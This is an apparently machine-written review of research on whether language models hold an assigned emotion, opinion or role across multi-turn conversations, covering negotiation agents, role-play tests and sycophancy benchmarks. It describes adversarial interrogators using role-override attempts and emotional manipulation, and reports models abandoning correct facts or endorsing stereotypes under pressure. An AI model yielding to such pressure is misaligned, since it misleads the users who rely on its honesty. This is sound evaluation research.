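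The unhappy speaker's mood usually changed more than the other speaker's. In one conversation, both assigned moods are very excited, but Alex's is very unpleasant and Marie's is very pleasant. In a ready-made greeting, Alex predicts a disaster, and Marie laughs it off. In the next line, the first that the model wrote for Alex, Alex calls Marie impossible and adds, "I love that about you." One message later, Alex is pumping a fist in the air.

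The pairing of an unpleasant, excited speaker with a neutral, calm one is closest to Dana talking to a composed service agent. The unhappy speaker also became more positive in this pairing. With Llama 3.2, both speakers' valence rose, so they didn't just converge on a value between their starting points. Mistral's unhappy speakers became more positive too, but the valence gap with their partners shrank only from 1.1 to 0.8 points. The arousal gap almost closed for all four models. According to Fazzi and colleagues, the unhappy speakers calmed down only slightly, so much of the narrowing must have come from the calm partner becoming livelier.

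The directive only described how the character "currently" felt, so these changes didn't violate it. But they show that a mood assigned once, at the top of the prompt, can disappear even when the other party offers nothing in return.

### Greetings, farewells and other complications

Some of the convergence may come from how the conversations began and ended. One speaker opened with the ready-made greeting. If the first-round figures include that greeting, the starting gap partly reflects a line the model didn't write, and the model's own lines may never have been that far apart. Alex's sudden change fits this explanation.

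Late in the conversations, the speakers often ran out of things to say. In one, Ana and Jacob start saying goodbye after about six rounds and continue for the remaining 13, sometimes only with emojis. Fazzi and colleagues describe such loops as common but don't report how many conversations had them. Goodbyes sound much alike whatever the speaker's emotion, so the last-round gap may understate how different the speakers still were while they had something to talk about. This problem is less of a concern for Gemma 2's convergence, which happened by round eight, than for Llama 3's, which came near the end.

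The automatic rater is a smaller problem. If it pulled extreme scores towards the middle, it would shrink the gap in the first round as well as the last, so this alone couldn't make the gap close. However, valence and arousal scores can't show whether an angry speaker became frightened, and ten conversations per pairing are too few for precise estimates.

The study also lacks a comparison to isolate the partner's influence, such as an unhappy speaker talking for 20 rounds to an equally unhappy one. Without this comparison, the results could mean that the speaker follows a cheerful partner or that it returns to a friendly default tone.

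### Convergence in style and opinion

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) includes such a comparison, but with assigned opinions instead of emotions. Newer models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4.1, debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model told to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Each model also debated a copy of itself, which shows where its way of talking ends up without a different model's influence.

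They converted each message into an embedding, then compared the final messages:

contraction = 1 − (distance between A and B after debating each other) ÷ (distance between A and B after each debated itself)

If two models end 10 units apart after debating themselves and 6 units apart after debating each other, the contraction is 40%. The average over 17 pairs was 23.6%, so the models became more alike but remained quite distinct. Contraction varied widely between pairs. It was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended very slightly further apart after debating each other than after debating themselves.

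The two models in a pair also influenced each other unequally. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own usual endpoint (0) towards its partner's (1). On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.665 of the way and Claude Haiku 0.266. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 led their partners to flatter more, which would make it harder for a partner playing an angry customer to stay in role.

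Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move from their assigned opinions towards neutral, and some GPT models told to oppose a proposal came to support it, but Grok kept a strongly supportive stance. The models reported these stances in a questionnaire, so they may differ from what the models argued. The embeddings measure content and style together and don't isolate emotion. Even so, the differences between pairs are a good reason to test Dana with service agents from several companies, because a model that stays angry with one agent might not with another.

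A simple formula can describe how such changes build up over a conversation. In Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, two copies of a model with opposing personas discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. Each reply ends with a decision, which the researchers remove before the other copy receives the text, so only the arguments carry over. Suppose that in each round, a disagreeing pair has a probability b of starting to agree and an agreeing pair has a probability a of falling out again. If every pair starts in disagreement, then:

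share agreeing after t rounds = b ÷ (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^t)

With invented values of b = 0.20 and a = 0.05, 20% of pairs agree after one round, 35% after two and 75% after ten. Simhi and colleagues fitted a and b to three open models. The formula's predictions were off by 7.06 percentage points on average, compared with 12.22 for a prediction that stayed constant across rounds. The researchers kept only conversations that began in disagreement, so any change of mind by one side counted as agreement. Agreement would therefore have risen somewhat even if the models had switched at random.

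The formula is useful for thinking about emotion because its curve is smooth even though each pair changes abruptly. If the average anger of 100 simulated customers falls steadily over ten rounds, each customer may have become slightly less angry with every reply, or each may have dropped the anger all at once, at different times. Average curves like those of Fazzi and colleagues can't distinguish the two. The difference matters a great deal in a training simulation, because a trainee will notice a customer who suddenly becomes pleasant.

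### Cheerfulness and alarm in groups

Conversations between models tend to be pleasant even when nobody assigns a mood. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models talk in simulated chatrooms where each participant had a social role. They scored the messages with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, and compared them with chats between people. The models' messages were clearly more positive and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the closest to human chat, and its scores didn't differ detectably from those in one of the two human datasets.

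Bian and colleagues suggest that models amplify each other's optimism because each one replies to messages that are already agreeable. The averages can't confirm this, since models that were cheerful from their first line would produce the same result. An experiment with group size supports the idea somewhat better. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five, up to the maximum of 32, but this is only one small model. The human chats were friendly conversations between crowd workers with nothing at stake, so they don't show how angry a customer should sound.

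In a more alarming setting, models can become alike by becoming afraid. *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulates crowds in which a language model controls each person's emotions. About every three seconds, the model receives a person's personality, current valence and arousal, recent memories, and a description of nearby people's faces, gestures and voices. It then chooses a new expression and a target emotion, and the software moves the person's emotion halfway to that target. For example, if a person's valence is 0.4 and the target is −0.6, it moves to −0.1.

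Although no rule in the program copies emotion from one person to another, alarm spread outwards from a few frightened people, and part of the crowd stayed alarmed. Whether the crowd panicked depended on its members' personalities and on the language model. Unlike Dana, these characters have no emotion to maintain, because the prompt asks the model to update their feelings each time. But Durupinar's results are a reason not to assume that a partner's influence always makes a character happier. A model playing a calm rescuer might well start to express a victim's fear.

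### Haggling with an assigned emotion

In most of these conversations, the speakers have nothing to gain or lose, but in a negotiation they want different things, and a side that gives way gets a worse deal. Luca and colleagues had a buyer and a seller, both played by the same model, haggle over 350 real products, from groceries to houses. Each side could have any of five emotions or none, which gives 36 combinations. With five models, two budgets and three repetitions, this makes 378,000 negotiations. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

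The buyer has no information about what the product cost the seller, and the seller has none about the buyer's budget. After each round, GPT-4o mini extracts the seller's latest price and classifies the buyer's response as accepting, rejecting or continuing. A negotiation that reaches the maximum number of rounds counts as a deadlock.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer rejects | Deadlock | Average length in turns | Average discount when there is a deal |
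|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 6.1 | 0.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 13.9 | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 11.8 | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 12.7 | 8.0% |
| None | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 10.6 | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 13.6 | 10.1% |

These deal rates are low partly because half of the negotiations are designed to end without a deal. In that half, the buyer's budget is only 80% of what the seller paid for the product, and the seller is told not to sell below cost. In the other half, the buyer's budget is 20% above the retail price. If all the deals had come from this second half, happy buyers would have closed about 58% of the possible deals and angry buyers about 0.8%. The true figures are a little lower because the models sometimes agreed to deals they should have refused.

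Because half of the negotiations were impossible, up to 50 percentage points of the angry buyers' 87% rejection rate may have been correct refusals. Happy buyers rejected only 30% of all negotiations, so they must often have kept haggling until time ran out.

The seller's emotion mattered less than the buyer's. Deal rates ranged from 5.95% with angry sellers to 17.98% with surprised ones. Luca and colleagues point out that the buyer makes the final decision, so the buyer's emotion affects the outcome more directly.

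The reported price cuts per round were largest for angry buyers, averaging 12.7% of the retail price, against 4.5% for happy buyers. This is weak evidence that anger helps buyers, especially as angry buyers almost never bought anything. The measure is the total price cut divided by the number of rounds, so a single large cut produces a higher figure if the buyer leaves after three turns than if the buyer stays for 14. The percentages also appear to be average cuts in dollars divided by the average price of all the products, about $1.5 million, so they mostly reflect the sale of houses.

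### Tactics or emotion?

The behavioural instructions that came with each emotion could alone have caused these differences. They also read as advice to a seller, and the study lists no separate set for buyers. For example, a fearful character is told to "protect margins cautiously", which makes little sense for a buyer.

Removing the behavioural instructions barely changed the deal rates. Averaged over all the seller's emotions, angry buyers made deals in 0.41% of these negotiations and happy buyers in 28.87%. The emotion label, together with whatever the models associate with it, was therefore enough to produce the effect. In each of the five models, the deal rate was below 1% with angry buyers and between 24% and 34% with happy buyers.

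It is less clear whether the buyers sounded angry. Luca and colleagues write that seven people compared the intended emotions with the ones they perceived, which would be a manipulation check, and that the two agreed in about 72% to 86% of cases. But according to its caption, the table with nearly the same range of figures shows how often people agreed with GPT-4o mini on whether the buyer had accepted, rejected or continued. If the caption is right, the figures don't measure emotion. Even if the text is right, there is only one figure for each model and emotion, so the figures can't show whether the emotion was still there at the end of the negotiation.

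### What a deal rate can and cannot prove

A difference in deal rates this large proves that the directive had an effect, but not that the emotion lasted, because three kinds of buyer would all count as rejections. One stays angry for six turns and walks out. Another opens angrily, turns courteous by the third turn and then declines because the price is too high. A third is polite throughout but refuses because it inferred from the word "anger" that it should.

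The angry buyers' negotiations were also short, averaging 3.3 turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they can't show whether the anger would have lasted through a longer conversation. The happy buyers talked for longer, but happiness is close to the models' default tone, so a happy buyer who lost the assigned emotion might not sound very different. To link the outcome to the emotion, a researcher would have to score the emotion in each message and check, for example, whether the buyers who softened were the ones who went on to agree.

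Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, compared a wider range of emotions. They gave a negotiator in debt cases one of 28 emotion labels and ran the same 20 scenarios 20 times with each label. Several labels changed the negotiator's average score significantly compared with a prompt that named no emotion. A model judged how well the negotiator bargained, giving higher scores for holding out for the target and making concrete proposals, and lower scores for vagueness and giving in. A negotiator given the label "anger" could therefore score highly without expressing any anger.

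An emotional instruction can change an outcome even when the emotion is random. In the debt cases, a negotiator with randomly drawn emotions achieved 40.6% of the possible gain on average, counting failed negotiations as zero. Two models with no emotion in their prompts achieved 5.0% and 8.8%. Perhaps almost any emotional instruction makes a polite model less likely to concede. However, the comparison rests on 20 scenarios, and random emotions brought no such benefit in negotiations about disaster rescue, surgery or a student's bedtime.

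Long and colleagues then trained one program to choose an emotion for each turn and a small language model to write a matching reply. They contrast this with earlier systems such as EmoDebt, which searched for good sequences of emotions in debt negotiations but left the model that wrote the replies unchanged. On the debt cases, the trained system achieved 72.2% of the possible gain, compared with 38.4% for a version trained and tested without emotion labels.

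The labels were clearly useful to the trained system, but their meaning may have changed during training, which rewarded good bargaining and never checked whether a reply expressed the chosen emotion. "Anger" could therefore have come to mean little more than a certain kind of counteroffer. The main results include no test of whether a reader would recognise the emotions.

### Debtors who threaten, deceive and stonewall

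Most of the bargaining partners so far have opposed the other side only by wanting a different price. In *EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a creditor negotiates a repayment date with deliberately difficult debtors, all played by GPT-4o mini. Some have a fixed negative emotion (anger, sadness, fear or disgust). Others use a tactic, such as threatening to default or take legal action, making false promises, or refusing to answer questions.

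The creditor's emotion changes during the conversation. After each message, a model labels the debtor's emotion, and a table of payoffs determines the creditor's emotional response. For an angry debtor, neutral and surprise have the highest payoff, anger has a lower one, and fear has a payoff of zero. If at least four of the debtor's last five emotions are negative, a statistical model replaces the table. It uses the emotions so far to infer which of four strategies, from cooperative to confrontational, fits the situation, then chooses an emotion to suit that strategy.

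This helped DeepSeek-7B, a small model playing the creditor, with some debtors. Its success rate rose from 50% to 75% with sad debtors and from 40% to 60% with disgusted ones, but stayed at 75% with angry ones. The rise from 70% to 80% with fearful debtors could easily be due to chance, since each setting had only 50 scenarios. GPT-4o mini could not improve with angry debtors because it already reached agreement with all of them without help.

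Small models with the system obtained better repayment terms from threatening and stonewalling debtors than larger models without it, though their conversations were slightly longer. Larger models handled deception better, which Long and colleagues attribute to the models' broader training.

The debtors were probably less difficult than these descriptions suggest. Their prompt includes the instruction "Always move closer to the creditor's last proposed timeline" and describes their goal as a cooperative agreement. A stonewalling debtor must both refuse to negotiate and make steady concessions, and an angry debtor has to express frustration "while remaining civil". If such a debtor gives in, the model may have been following its other instructions.

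The study reports no manipulation check for the debtors' assigned emotions. The system labels every message from a debtor, but these labels would make a poor check. According to the labelling prompt, resistance in debt collection usually indicates anger, and "I'm struggling" combined with pushback is an example of anger rather than fear. A frightened debtor who asked for more time could easily be labelled angry.

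### An emotion for every turn

Of these negotiation systems, only *EmoMAS* comes with a clear measure of whether the negotiator expressed the intended emotion while the opponent was pressing. The system combines advice from three programs. One uses a payoff table like the creditor's, one learns by trial and error which emotions lead to agreement, and one prompts a language model to judge which emotion would be psychologically plausible. The system gives more weight to whichever program has been most reliable so far, then picks the emotion with the highest total:

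score of an emotion = sum over the three programs of (program's reliability × its confidence in that emotion)

The opponents' tactics had a large effect on outcomes. In negotiations over surgery dates, an ordinary GPT-4o mini negotiator reached agreement in 86% of cases with an ordinary opponent. The rate fell to 70% when the opponent made threats, 58% when the opponent played the victim, and 20% when the opponent used deadlines and scarcity. With *EmoMAS*, the rates were 84%, 80%, 70% and 50%, in the same order. As with the haggling buyers, these rates don't measure anyone's emotion.

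Long and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the negotiators in a disaster-rescue scenario, where a robot negotiates with injured survivors over how long they must wait. One measure was whether the negotiator expressed the emotion selected for it, and another was whether the emotion matched its offer. The results are for opponents who applied pressure through deadlines and scarcity.

| What selects the emotion | Expresses it, Qwen-1.5B | Expresses it, GPT-4o mini | Matches the offer, Qwen-1.5B | Matches the offer, GPT-4o mini |
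|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 87.3% | 95.6% | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Trial and error | 85.8% | 91.5% | 53.1% | 65.7% |
| Psychological plausibility | 86.7% | 94.6% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| All three combined | 89.5% | 95.6% | 63.5% | 78.6% |

Even a very small model expressed the selected emotion most of the time, but choosing a suitable emotion was much harder. The negotiators that relied on the payoff table or on trial and error sometimes sounded happy while talking to frightened disaster victims, because they were following a directive to express the wrong emotion.

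The percentages are presumably shares of replies, although the published formula would give the number of occurrences per conversation. A judge that knows which emotion to look for may also credit it too readily. Without the same measure for a neutral opponent, the results can't show how much the pressure reduced compliance.

Most importantly, the negotiators' emotion was chosen again at every turn, which is like reminding Dana to be angry before each message, while the speakers in the 20-round conversations were given their mood only once, at the start. The reminders may explain why the negotiators did so well, but the two studies also differ in models, scoring and conversation length. A researcher could test this by giving the same model the same emotion, once at the start in half of the conversations and before every reply in the other half.

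## Tests with a deliberately adversarial counterpart

Researchers can also set up a counterpart whose main task is to make a model abandon its role or position. The difficult debtors and negotiators, by contrast, bargained for better terms, and any effect on the other side's emotion was a by-product. Most tests with a deliberately adversarial counterpart check whether the model keeps to facts, opinions or rules, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether it keeps an assigned emotion.

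### Target, interrogator and judge

In the usual arrangement, an interrogator puts pressure on the model under test (the target), and a judge scores the target's replies. The interrogator is usually a second model, and its prompt normally lists tactics such as appeals to authority, emotional appeals and attempts to make the target contradict itself.

Models give in more often to an interrogator that adapts to their latest reply than to one that follows a fixed script. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up a correct fact when a user keeps disagreeing. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in to an adaptive interrogator in 50% of conversations and to a fixed script in 20%. Over 25 turns, it gave in in 92% of conversations when the interrogator was Claude Sonnet 5 and 75% when it was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A score from such a test therefore depends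 on the interrogator as well as the model being tested, which makes scores from different tests hard to compare.

*Enhancing Role-playing Systems through Aggressive Queries* (Tang, Ou and colleagues, 2024), an early test of role-playing models, used traps instead of open pressure. It hid false premises in friendly conversation, for example by sending greetings to Harry Potter's parents, who died when he was young. It tested models playing 190 characters and scored their replies for facts, personality, values, background and self-awareness. Most models scored a little over 2 on a five-point scale. A model could answer accurately when warned about the trap, so the errors came mostly from failing to detect it. None of the five scores covers emotion, so a model could avoid every trap while replying in a flat tone.

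*τ-Emotion-Bench* reverses the roles by assigning the emotion to the simulated user and making the service agent the target. The user's instructions are to show the emotion in every message and let it affect their patience and willingness to share information. Researchers still need to check that the emotion lasts.

### Six tactics against three service roles

Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, tested roles that companies give to models. Llama 3.3 70B played a healthcare assistant, a customer support agent and a financial adviser. Each role had three or four rules, such as never diagnosing an illness or never guaranteeing a return. The interrogator, also Llama 3.3 70B, had ten turns and six tactics: attempts to override the role, ethical probing, contradiction, confusion, challenges to authority,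 and emotional manipulation. In the comparison condition, it used only attempts to override the role.

The table shows how three of the scores changed between the single-tactic and multi-tactic conditions. All run from 0 to 1, and a higher rule-breaking score is worse.

| Role | Consistency | Fidelity to the role | Rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare assistant | 0.831 → 0.614 | 0.742 → 0.531 | 0.094 → 0.287 |
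| Customer support agent | 0.864 → 0.667 | 0.783 → 0.612 | 0.071 → 0.231 |
| Financial adviser | 0.847 → 0.638 | 0.761 → 0.574 | 0.083 → 0.264 |

Most of the loss of consistency came from changes of tone rather than contradictions. Under emotional manipulation, the models often switched between a formal and an empathetic manner. As the healthcare assistant, GPT-4o mini (0.681) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.712) scored somewhat higher overall than Llama (0.634).

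Each role included a general manner of speaking but no assigned emotion. The test is mainly about rules and roles, and tone counts only as part of the consistency score.

### What the consistency score measures

Shouqi and colleagues calculate consistency from a count of tone shifts and the rate of contradictions:

consistency = 1 − contradiction rate − 0.1 × number of tone shifts

Negative results count as zero. Each drop in the table is about 0.2, which is equivalent to two more tone shifts in a ten-turn conversation.

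Like other measures of stability, the formula contains no term for the tone that the role requires. Suppose Dana never contradicts herself and is under orders to stay angry throughout. Four versions of her ten replies would score as follows:

| Dana's replies | Tone shifts | Consistency | Obeys the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry in all ten | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Courteous in all ten | 0 | 1.0 | No |
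| Angry once, then courteous nine times | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| Alternating between shouting and icy sarcasm | 9 | 0.1 | Yes |

The last row assumes that the scoring program would treat shouting and sarcasm as different tones. It might not, because it detects tone with rules and keywords. The program also counts shifts without adjusting for the conversation's length, so a conversation twice as long, with equally frequent shifts, would lose twice as many points for them.

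Three experts scored 60 of the turns by hand, and their consistency scores correlated with the program's at 0.75. This is fairly good agreement, but because the experts used the same scoring guide as the program, it is evidence that the program applied the guide well, not that the guide captures what matters in a role. For example, a healthcare assistant that becomes gentler with a distressed user loses points, although many people would call this good care.

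The single-tactic condition is a weak baseline because it also pressures the model to abandon its role. The drop in consistency from 0.83–0.86 with a single repeated tactic to 0.61–0.67 with varied tactics therefore compares two kinds of pressure. Without a matched neutral conversation, the test can't show how far consistency would have fallen from 1 through length alone.

The timing of the failures is also hard to interpret. Rule violations were rare in the first three turns and much more frequent after the sixth. Shouqi and colleagues conclude that exposing a model's weaknesses takes sustained pressure. But the interrogator favoured easier tactics in the first three turns and could use the harder ones only later. The late failures may therefore reflect harder tactics, a longer conversation, or both. Using the tactics in random order would separate the two explanations. If emotional manipulation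 worked as well on the second turn as on the eighth, the length of the conversation would matter little.

The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. The text refers to all six tactics, but a table of the roles lists only three or four for each, and the customer support agent's list doesn't include emotional manipulation. That agent's consistency still fell by 0.197, nearly as much as the healthcare assistant's 0.217. If the list is right, something other than emotional manipulation caused the customer support agent's drop.

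### Holding an assigned opinion

An assigned opinion is closer in form to an emotional directive. For the SYCON-Bench benchmark in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) gave models one side of 100 debate questions and told them to maintain it. After each of the first four replies, the user disagreed and asked again for the model's thoughts, using the same message each time. The message contained no argument, so it gave the model no new reason to change its position.

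Hong and colleagues use two measures. Turn of Flip counts the turns a model holds its position before first departing from it, up to five. Number of Flip counts how often the model moves away from the position or back to it between consecutive replies, up to four.

| Model | Turns held | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 1.03 |
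| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 0.02 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 |

Even in 2025, the larger models hardly changed their positions. The smallest Qwen model in the table usually gave in almost immediately, but then switched back and forth (2.63 flips) instead of settling on the user's side. Checking only the last reply would miss this switching.

Both measures would also work for emotion if researchers report them together. In the earlier example of two models told to be angry, the one that was angry for six replies and then softened would score six turns held and one flip. The one that was joyful from the start would score zero on both, and zero is the best possible score for flips.

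A named character helped some models keep their position. When the prompt told Qwen2.5 7B to reason as a person called Andrew, it kept its position for 4.02 turns instead of 0.83. This is encouraging for role-play, but the Andrew prompt was meant to promote objectivity, which is quite different from maintaining an emotion such as rage.

The debate results show that a capable model can follow a standing instruction through repeated disagreement. They apply only partly to emotion, because a model can keep its position while its tone changes completely. Dana could demand her money back in every message while becoming steadily more polite, and a judge who checked only her position would find nothing wrong. The pressure was also mild, with only four objections and no emotional appeals.

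### Longer and more varied disagreement

*SPINE* applies much more pressure. Its interrogator plays a user who is sure of a false belief and argues for it for up to 25 turns. It can use 23 kinds of fallacious argument or plain disagreement. The target models should stick to correct facts and refuse to endorse stereotypes, but they have no assigned role or position. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model endorsed the false belief or the stereotype.

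| Model | Facts, by turn 5 | Facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that a model got wrong before any pressure. The percentages can only rise over time, because a conversation ends at the first endorsement. As with the first failing turn, judging errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of replies, it would report a failure in 22% of 25-turn conversations in which the model never gave in. Errors on this scale could explain GPT-5.6 Terra's 20% on stereotypes but not rates above 60%. Five turns are too few to show that a model will keep resisting.

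The target's position weakened most often when the interrogator appealed to emotion. This happened in 44.3% of those turns, compared with 25.6% for appeals to credibility, 20.0% for faulty logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. The interrogator chose when to use each tactic, so it may have used emotional appeals mainly when the target was already wavering. Assigning tactics at random would show whether emotional appeals themselves were more effective.

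When Tang and colleagues could inspect a model's reasoning at the moment it gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. A model playing an angry customer might similarly turn polite while its reasoning still mentioned the instruction to stay angry, but *SPINE* tested facts and ethical judgements and didn't score tone.

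### Sympathy is different from giving in

A change under pressure isn't always a failure. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise SYCON-Bench for not separating surrender from justified changes of mind, and argue that some other tests penalise ordinary sympathy. Their own test scores each conversation on whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and, separately, on whether it acknowledges what the user has said about their feelings and circumstances.

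For example, a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and insists that the colleague did it deliberately. A model fails on judgement if it agrees without evidence, and on acknowledgement if it corrects the claim but ignores the frustration. If the colleague then admits that it was deliberate, the model should change its view.

Eight recent models each had 500 such conversations, in which a simulated user sent five messages. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed on judgement in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test it, but most of them rarely failed to acknowledge feelings. A prompt that put accuracy first reversed this pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures of judgement fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its failures of acknowledgement rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. GPT-6 Astra's failures of judgement fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its failures of acknowledgement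 rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

A test of assigned emotion needs the same distinctions. A calm debt collector who acknowledges a debtor's fear is still calm, and a customer whose assigned emotion is conditional may soften after a refund.

The accuracy prompt was meant to protect the models' judgement, but it also changed their manner. A directive telling Dana not to give in could similarly make her colder without making her angrier. This is a guess about role-play, because Pulipaka and colleagues didn't assign an emotion.

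### Nervousness that costs votes

In the party game Mafia, some players are secretly killers, and the players debate and vote on whom to eliminate. Anyone who seems nervous attracts suspicion. *MafiaPersona* describes games between seven models with assigned personalities, where a model that reveals its personality is less likely to survive. The pressure therefore comes from the game's incentives as well as the other players. Dana would face a similar conflict if the shop gave refunds only to polite customers.

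One of the personalities is high in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and emotional instability. It raised nervousness in models from all five companies in the study, with effect sizes (d) between 1.80 and 4.07. d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that models can express something close to an assigned emotion when that emotion is against their character's interests.

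The large average effect doesn't show whether the nervousness lasted from the first debate to the last. To find out how much the penalty suppressed it, a researcher would need to test the same personality in a game that didn't penalise nervousness. Whole personalities were also hard to recognise. Two methods of identifying them agreed in only 26.7% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

The study also compared the players' speech with 697 records of their reasoning. Some traits appeared in the reasoning but not in the speech, while efforts to make a good impression were stronger in the speech. A frightened player would sensibly hide their nerves, so scoring speech alone could count good acting as disobedience. The directive has to specify whether the character should feel nervous, look nervous, or both.

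### Stories with a difficult player

In interactive fiction, a model narrates a story and a player decides what one of the characters does. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 100 stories based on film synopses to test whether narrators keep to established facts and plot rules. A second model played a difficult player who tried, for example, to skip ahead in the plot or accuse a character before there was any evidence. A third checked each of the narrator's replies and ended the story at the first confirmed conflict with the facts or rules. The best of six narrators, GPT-5.2, completed 20 turns without a confirmed conflict in 42% of the stories.

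Some of the plot rules have the same form as emotional directives. "The player remains undercover until exposed" must hold for part of the story, much like an order to stay angry. A rule that one event must come before another is like "soften only if the agent solves the problem".

Ma and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini with a cooperative player, a comparison that few adversarial tests include. The rates per 100 turns below are calculated from their percentages and average lengths.

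| | Difficult player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in turns | 22.2 | 46.1 |
| Stories with a conflict of fact | 60% | 56% |
| Stories with a broken plot rule | 26% | 9% |
| Conflicts of fact per 100 turns | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Broken plot rules per 100 turns | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Stories without any conflict | 5% | 19% |

Per turn, the difficult player roughly doubled conflicts of fact and multiplied broken plot rules by six. The percentage of stories with a conflict of fact was almost the same for difficult and cooperative players, but the cooperative stories lasted twice as long, which gave the narrator twice as many chances to make a mistake. Tests of emotion that stop at the first failure should report rates per turn for the same reason.

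Pressure was only part of the problem, since 81% of the stories with a cooperative player also ended in conflict. The comparison could also overstate the effect of pressure, because a cooperative player may make the narrator's job easier than a neutral one would.

With a memory system, GPT-4o mini broke plot rules under pressure in 4% of stories instead of 26%, but it ignored the player's actions in 38%, up from 13%. A model could keep Dana angry in the same unhelpful way, by ignoring what the agent writes. The study shows how a test can separate the effect of pressure from that of length. But it covers facts and rules, which a narrator can respect in any mood, so it doesn't measure whether a model keeps an assigned emotion.

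### Questioning characters and real people

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated people with a method borrowed from police interrogation. A model asks a simulated person ten questions about matters such as age, work and family, then asks 40 more that follow up on the answers, and later repeats the first ten. The test covered eight systems for simulating people, with ten characters each, and 63 real people who answered as themselves.

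A character can avoid contradictions by dodging questions, so Kim and colleagues combine two shares, the share of replies without a contradiction (A) and the share that actually answer the question (B):

internal consistency = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

| Respondents | Without contradiction | Answers the question | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
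| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Real people contradicted themselves more often than several of the systems did, so expecting no contradictions at all is unrealistic. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas* trains its model, Consistent LLM, by rewarding consistency. The model seldom contradicted itself, but it answered only a fifth of the questions.

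The test covers the facts that a character asserts. Kim and colleagues deliberately leave out tone and style because these vary naturally with the situation, so the scores are not evidence about emotion. The human comparison would be worth copying with one change. The 63 participants did not have to play someone else, as a role-playing model does, so a fairer comparison for Dana would be people told to play an angry customer and stay angry while an agent tries to soothe them. Nobody should expect a model to be steadier than those people unless the directive explicitly asks for it.

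### Contradicting a preference or a feeling

Sometimes a user contradicts the system prompt without any hostility. Koo, Kim and Lim (2026), in *I Know, but I Don't Know!*, gave models a description of the user, such as "I like to play with my dolls", and then a message in which the user denied it. They sorted the replies into those that kept to the description, those that went along with the user, and those that wavered. Their score is equivalent to:

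adherence = (1 + share keeping to the description − share going along with the user) ÷ 2

A score of 0.5 means both kinds of reply were equally common. With a single message, Claude 3.5 scored 0.52, Llama 3.1 0.49, Mistral 0.34 and ChatGPT 0.18. ChatGPT's score corresponds to about 17% of replies that kept to the description and 82% that followed the user. Adding earlier conversation changed the scores only moderately. Very few replies wavered between the two.

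Going along with the user is often sensible here, because people know whether they like dolls and a stored description may be out of date. The study tests which source a model relies on for information about the user, not about its own character. A service agent can't speak with the same authority about Dana's feelings, so the low scores are weak evidence that a model would drop an assigned emotion on request.

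The last study again concerns another person's emotion rather than one assigned to the model. In *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts*, Oram, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) showed models a conversation with a person seeking help, followed by a claim that exaggerated or weakened that person's emotion. The claim was worded as a neutral question, a suggestion beginning "Looks like", or an assertion beginning "Clearly". GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral 7B all disagreed with the claim less often as its wording became firmer.

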